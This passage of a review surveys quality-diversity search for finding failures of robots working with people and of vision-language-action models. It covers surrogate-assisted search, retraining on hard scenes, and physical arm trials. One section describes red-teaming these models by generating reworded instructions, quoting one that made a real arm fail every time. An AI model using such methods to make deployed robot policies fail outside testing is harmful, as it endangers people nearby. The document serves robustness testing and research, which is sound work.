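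The result matters because people differ in many more ways than these two. But both surrogate methods did well in teleoperation, where the search also varied the person's steering. In the labelling task, varying the person revealed few new kinds of failure, which Bhatt and colleagues attribute to the limits they set on speed and rationality.

### More parameters and more measures

All of these searches used two measures and at most nine parameters. A scene with more objects or people would need more parameters. CMA-MAE's memory use and computing time per scenario grow with the square of the number of parameters, because it learns how every pair of parameters varies together. With 10,000 parameters, it would have to learn about 50 million variances and covariances.

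In *Training Diverse High-Dimensional Controllers by Scaling Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing*, Tjanaka, Fontaine and colleagues (2022) developed three versions of CMA-MAE that need less computation to train neural networks that control walking robots. One version learns how much each parameter varies but ignores the relations between them. Another keeps only a limited number of directions in which the parameters vary together, and the simplest uses the same fixed spread in all directions. On three of four walking tasks, these versions matched or beat a leading method based on reinforcement learning. DSAS avoids the quadratic growth in computation by searching its few gradient coefficients instead of the parameters. With either approach, more complex scenarios would still require enough simulations to train an accurate surrogate.

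Adding measures causes a different problem, because the number of cells in a grid grows exponentially. With 50 intervals per measure, two measures give 2,500 cells and four give 6.25 million. Bhatt and colleagues suggested fixing the number of cells and spreading them evenly over the space of measures, but the cells then become very large. Dividing a ten-measure space into 10,000 cells is like dividing each measure into only two or three intervals.

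In *Discount Model Search for Quality Diversity Optimization in High-Dimensional Measure Spaces*, Tjanaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that large cells can stall CMA-MAE on a benchmark that makes most solutions look alike. In an archive of 10,000 cells, CMA-MAE filled 81% of the cells with two measures but only 7% with ten. With ten measures, the 540 solutions it sampled at each step eventually landed in only about 30 cells. All solutions in a cell face the same threshold, so CMA-MAE had little indication of which ones led towards unexplored regions.

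Discount Model Search replaces the separate thresholds with a neural network that predicts a threshold for any combination of measures. Two solutions in the same cell can then have different thresholds, and the search moves towards the less explored side. It filled 96% of the archive with two measures and 89% with ten, but less than 4% in a task that used 10,000 landscape photographs to specify the variety wanted in portraits of hikers. It needs no gradients, so in principle it could work directly with a robot simulator.

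Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025), in *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization*, removed the cells from the search altogether. Their Soft QD score treats each solution as a lamp whose brightness is its objective value and whose light fades with distance in the space of measures. The brightest light at each point counts, and the score adds these values over the whole space. Because this sum is hard to calculate, their algorithm maximizes an approximation:

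Σ<sub>i</sub> *f*<sub>i</sub> − Σ<sub>pairs</sub> √(*f*<sub>i</sub>*f*<sub>j</sub>) exp(−*d*<sub>ij</sub>²/γ²)

Here *f*<sub>i</sub> is the objective value of solution *i*, *d*<sub>ij</sub> is the distance between the measures of two solutions, and γ sets how far apart solutions should be. Two solutions that each have an objective value of 100 together score 200 − 100 = 100 if their measures are identical, so the duplicate adds nothing. They score about 163 at a distance of γ and almost 200 when far apart. The algorithm therefore improves the solutions while pushing similar ones apart.

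Hedayatian and Nikolaidis tested the new algorithm on benchmark functions with 4, 8 and 16 measures and on image tasks. The gradient-based version of CMA-MAE, which DSAS uses, did slightly better with four measures. The new algorithm did better with 16, although the difference in QD-score was not significant. In an image task with seven measures, the new algorithm's QD-score was about 2,550, compared with 390 for the gradient-based CMA-MAE. The new algorithm needs gradients of the objective and the measures. A surrogate could supply them, as it does in DSAS, but its errors would then also affect the search.

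The group's 2026 search for failures in vision-language-action (VLA) models still used only two measures. These models are learned policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. Zhao and colleagues varied 25 parameters, including object positions, lighting and the camera's position, and looked for scenarios that produced different patterns of activity inside the model. Each pattern consisted of 1,024 to 4,096 numbers, depending on the model. They compressed each pattern to two numbers, which kept only about half of the variation between scenarios. Zhao and colleagues call this loss a limitation and suggest that Soft QD could make the compression unnecessary.

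## What trials on physical robots show

To check that the labelling failures did not occur only in simulation, Bhatt and colleagues repeated four scenarios from the SAS and DSAS archives with a real arm, a Kinova JACO, as Fontaine and Nikolaidis had done for the joystick task. A user copied the simulated person's movements while a depth camera tracked the user's hand, and the robot used the hand's movements to guess the next box.

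### Four labelling scenarios on a real arm

In one scenario, the robot recognized the person's goal too late. The person had labelled box G1 and the robot had stamped G3, so the robot still had to stamp G1 and G2, and G2 was closer. To avoid the person, the robot's rule is to go to G2 if the person is heading for G1 or G3, and to G1 if the person is heading for G2. Suppose the robot estimates the probabilities that the person is heading for G1, G2 and G3 as 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. Then G2 gets a weight of 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 and G1 gets 0.4, so the arm moves mainly towards G2, even though G2 is the person's most likely goal.

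The weight on G2 is one minus the probability that the person is going there, so the arm favours G2 until that probability passes one half. With two possible goals, the more likely one has a probability of at least one half, so the problem can't arise. With three, the most likely goal can have a probability of little more than a third. In the re-enactment the person was going to G2, and when the robot recognized this, it had to go all the way back to G1.

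According to Bhatt and colleagues, the robot still counted G1 as a possible goal for the person, who had already labelled it. If the robot ruled out G1, the illustrative probabilities for G2 and G3 would rise to 0.57 and 0.43, and the arm would correctly move mainly towards G1. That might be a simple fix for this kind of delay, but it would not help when all three boxes are still unlabelled.

In another scenario, the robot failed even though the probability it assigned to a wrong box never exceeded 0.3. The arm took a straight path from one part of the L-shaped table to the other and came close to its joint limits or to hitting itself. It then had to move to a different position and plan a new path, which took a long time. Better guessing would not have prevented this delay. Bhatt and colleagues had included wrong-box probability as a measure partly to find failures like this one, in which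 the robot infers the person's goal correctly.

A third delay came from the order of the work. The person went to G1 and then G2, while the robot went to G2 and then G1. They worked smoothly until both needed G3 and one had to wait. The robot could have avoided this by going from G2 to G3 and leaving G1 until last, but its policy sends it to the nearest suitable box each time. Bhatt and colleagues call the scenario simple but unanticipated.

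The remaining re-enactment was hardly a failure. G3 lay close to the person's route to G2, and the robot's probability for a wrong box reached 0.9. The arm slowed down, then continued to G3 once the person had reached G2. The mistake caused little delay, and the task took about an average time in simulation, 77 seconds. In the 31-second scenario from the search for good teamwork, the robot also gave a wrong box a probability of 0.8, but the boxes were close enough together for it to switch quickly. Wrong guesses cause the most delay when the arm has to travel far to correct them.

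The re-enactments show that these interactions can happen with a real arm and sensor if a person moves in a certain way. The user was copying a simulation, so the re-enactments are not evidence of how often people move that way.

### How realistic the simulated people are

Bhatt and colleagues give two reasons for not running a user study. The failures are rare, so a study in which people used the robot freely would need a very large number of participants. The robot's unexpected movements could also endanger them.

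A small study can easily miss a rare failure. If a failure occurs once in 500 runs, a study with 28 people, as many as in the gift-wrapping experiment, and five runs each would have about a 76% chance of missing it. It would take about 1,500 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once.

However, researchers could set up rare layouts deliberately rather than wait for them to come up by chance. In the main labelling experiments, the search varied only the positions of the boxes, so researchers could copy the positions it found and let people work as they liked. Such a study would be much smaller and would measure how often a bad layout leads to a delay, but the safety problem would remain.

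Free behaviour matters because the simulated people are simple, as Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge. The labelling model divides the space into squares the size of a box and treats the other boxes as obstacles. The simulated person gets a reward of 1 for reaching the right box, loses 0.01 for each straight step, and loses 1 for moving into an obstacle. The probability of a move depends exponentially on its value divided by 0.001. A move that is worse by one straight step is therefore about 22,000 times less likely than the best one, so the simulated person almost always takes the best route.

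The simulated person also ignores the robot's choice of box and waits if the robot is already working there. A real worker who saw the arm coming might hurry, hesitate, put the label down and take another, or learn after a few rounds which box the robot prefers. Some of these reactions would shorten the delays, and others could cause new ones. The search was allowed to vary the person's speed and rationality, but this did not add any such reactions.

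Bhatt and colleagues suggest using richer models of human behaviour and detailed simulators of caregiving. Nikolaidis proposes learning a compact description of human strategies from data and searching over it, much as the group used a network trained on human designs to search over game levels. This could produce more lifelike mistakes, but only the kinds found in the data.

Another limitation is that the method does not explain the failures it finds. Researchers worked out the explanations above, such as the late guess and the joint limits, by examining individual scenarios. An archive can hold more than a thousand scenarios, so examining them all by hand would be slow. Bhatt and colleagues hope to combine the search with methods that explain robot failures automatically.

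### Bugs in the simulation and the claim about deployed robots

SAS and DSAS also found scenarios that exploited bugs in the researchers' own software, which Bhatt and colleagues then fixed. Some box positions that the real arm could reach were out of reach in simulation because the file describing the arm's geometry contained small errors. Physical checks are necessary because a search for long task times will favour any error that makes the simulated robot slower than the real one. The search also can't detect errors that make the simulated robot faster, which hide real failures.

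In the abstract of the 2024 review, Nikolaidis writes that the framework reveals previously unknown failures in "deployed robotic systems interacting with people". The failures do seem to have been unknown, but "deployed" overstates the evidence. The review's case study covers the joystick and labelling tasks, with simulated people and robot policies from earlier research. Volunteers had used these policies in laboratory studies, which is different from everyday use at home or at work.

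Khatiri, Viña Barrientos and colleagues (2025), a different group, came closer to testing a deployed system. In *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems*, they used a tool to generate obstacle courses for ANYbotics' four-legged inspection robots. All eight engineers surveyed at the company rated the tests effective or very effective at finding unknown failures, but only three had used the tool themselves. Two of the study's authors work at ANYbotics, and the failure rates of the company's commercial software are confidential.

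### Retraining robots on the scenes they find hard

A list of failures is most useful if it helps improve the robot. Fontaine and Nikolaidis had repaired the joystick robot's cost function by hand. In the review, Nikolaidis suggested that an archive of failures could also serve as training data, and hypothesized that the archive's structure could make learning much more efficient.

Zhao and colleagues tested a version of this idea in 2026 with VLA models. Their method, Q-DEG, keeps the written instruction fixed and searches 25 scene parameters. It looks for scenes where the model fails sometimes but not always, because the model will later learn from its own successes. Q-DEG runs the model four times in each scene and scores the scene by its failure rate, except that a scene with four failures scores zero.

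Four runs give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate in a scene. If the true rate is 20%, all four runs will fail about 41% of the time, and the search will discard a scene that could have been useful. If the true rate is 90%, at least one run will fail about 34% of the time, and a fairly easy scene will count as hard.

Q-DEG proposes scenes with CMA-MAE and repairs those that no longer fit the instruction. For instance, if the instruction is to pick up the bowl next to the plate and the search has moved the two far apart, the repair brings them back together with as little change as possible. After the search, Q-DEG takes the shortest successful run from each scene where the model sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, and trains the model to imitate those runs. The training data also include 10% of the model's original data for the standard tasks, to limit forgetting.

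Zhao and colleagues applied Q-DEG to three VLA models on ten simulated pick-and-place tasks, with 3,200 runs per model, enough for 800 scenes. They compared it with two other ways of collecting scenes. One made small random changes to the standard scene, and the other used CMA-ES to search only for high failure rates. For each method, they set aside a fifth of the scenes for testing and trained on the rest. The table gives success rates in per cent. The last column shows the better of the other two methods' results on Q-DEG's test scenes.

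| Model | Standard tasks: before, after Q-DEG | Q-DEG's test scenes: before, after Q-DEG | Q-DEG's test scenes: after best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| π<sub>0</sub>-FAST | 96.8, 89.6 | 54.8, 56.1 | 51.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.2, 93.8 | 47.2, 69.1 | 55.6 |
| π<sub>0.5</sub> | 98.4, 95.6 | 38.0, 81.8 | 70.5 |

The largest gain was for π<sub>0.5</sub>, whose success rate on Q-DEG's test scenes rose from 38.03% to 81.81%. Training on scenes from CMA-ES raised the rate to 70.5%, so much of the gain did not depend on QD search. Q-DEG also found more usable scenes for this model than CMA-ES did, which gave the model more successful runs to train on. OpenVLA-OFT is a cleaner comparison because the two methods found similar numbers of scenes for it. Its success rate reached 69.1% with Q-DEG's scenes and 55.6% with those from CMA-ES, which suggests that variety in the scenes itself helps.

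Retraining π<sub>0</sub>-FAST raised its success rate on Q-DEG's test scenes by just over one percentage point and lowered it on the standard tasks by about seven. Retraining helped more on the scenes with random changes, where the success rate rose from 29% to 49%.

Models sometimes did better than with Q-DEG when they were trained and tested on scenes from the same other method. On scenes from CMA-ES, π<sub>0.5</sub> succeeded 69% of the time after training with CMA-ES and 58% after training with Q-DEG. On randomly changed scenes, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 82% of the time after training on such scenes and 78% after training with Q-DEG. Averaged over the standard tasks and all three sets of test scenes, Q-DEG gave the highest success rate for every model, but for π<sub>0.5</sub> its lead over CMA-ES was less than two percentage points.

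Zhao and colleagues also drew all 25 parameters uniformly from their full ranges. Most of the resulting scenes were too hard, so this wasted more runs than a search that stays near the limit of what a model can do. In 3,200 runs, uniform sampling produced no scenes with mixed results for π<sub>0</sub>-FAST, an average of 29 for OpenVLA-OFT and 179 for π<sub>0.5</sub>.

### Retrained models on a real arm

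For the physical trials, Zhao and colleagues used the same type of JACO arm as in the 2023 re-enactments. The arm had to grasp a bowl at the centre of the table in one task and a bowl next to a plate in the other. They trained π<sub>0.5</sub> on 40 simulated demonstrations of each task. Then they ran each search method for 832 runs in a simulated copy of the set-up and retrained the model on that method's successful runs. For a fair comparison, they gave the original model the same amount of extra training on the demonstrations.

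Each of the four resulting models had 20 trials per task. A trial was a success if the gripper got around the rim of the correct bowl within three minutes. The model trained with Q-DEG moved to the correct bowl more consistently than the others, which often ended up in the same wrong places. In the task with the plate, for example, the original model frequently moved to an empty area to the upper right of the bowl, and the model trained with CMA-ES often stopped to its lower right. Zhao and colleagues think these models had learned fixed positions from their training data.

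With 20 trials, small differences could easily be due to chance. A model that succeeds half the time would get 6 to 14 successes in about 96% of such tests. The trials tested whether retraining in simulation helps a real arm with two ordinary tasks. Unlike the 2023 re-enactments, they did not recreate the particular scenes in which the simulated arm had failed.

### Rewording the instruction

A companion study, *Red-Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation for Robust Robot Policies* (Srikanth, Liang and colleagues, 2026), did check particular failures on hardware. It kept the scene fixed and varied the wording of the instruction. Its method, Q-DIG, has an archive with eight cells, one for each style of wording, such as casual speech or step-by-step directions. A vision-language model writes new instructions, and the search favours those with the most variable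 outcomes, where the robot fails about half the time.

The researchers then tested some of these instructions on a real JACO arm that had to push a Coke can, with ten trials for each. The arm succeeded nine times with the original instruction. The project page, *Red Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation*, gives the wording of the others. The arm never succeeded with "meticulously exert force upon the aluminum beverage container", which worked four times out of ten in simulation. A long-winded casual request worked five times on the real arm and four in simulation. One set of step-by-step directions worked every time in both, and another worked eight times on the real arm and seven in simulation.

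After retraining on other instructions from Q-DIG, the arm succeeded seven times out of ten with the "meticulously" instruction. With the less reliable set of step-by-step directions, its successes rose only from eight to nine, which could easily be chance. In simulation, Q-DIG did not consistently outperform other ways of generating instructions. An earlier method gave a higher average success rate for OpenVLA-OFT (87.3% against Q-DIG's 82.1%), the methods were almost equal for π<sub>0.5</sub>, and Q-DIG did best for a third model, GR00T N1.6. However, GR00T's success rate with the original instructions fell from 77.0% to 64.8%.

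Srikanth and colleagues also showed 40 people pictures of simulated tasks and asked them to write instructions, then rank generated instructions by how human they sounded. Q-DIG's instructions ranked 1.67 on average, ahead of those from two other methods, at 2.10 and 2.24. This makes it more plausible that users would phrase requests the way Q-DIG does, although the participants did not work with a robot.

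Neither Q-DEG nor Q-DIG uses a surrogate model or simulates a person working beside the robot. Q-DIG could run for only 3 to 12 rounds because it has to simulate the robot several times for every instruction. Srikanth and colleagues suggest that surrogate models could reduce the amount of simulation needed. As of December 2026, the group appears to have published no later paper that combines a surrogate model with a person in the scenario.
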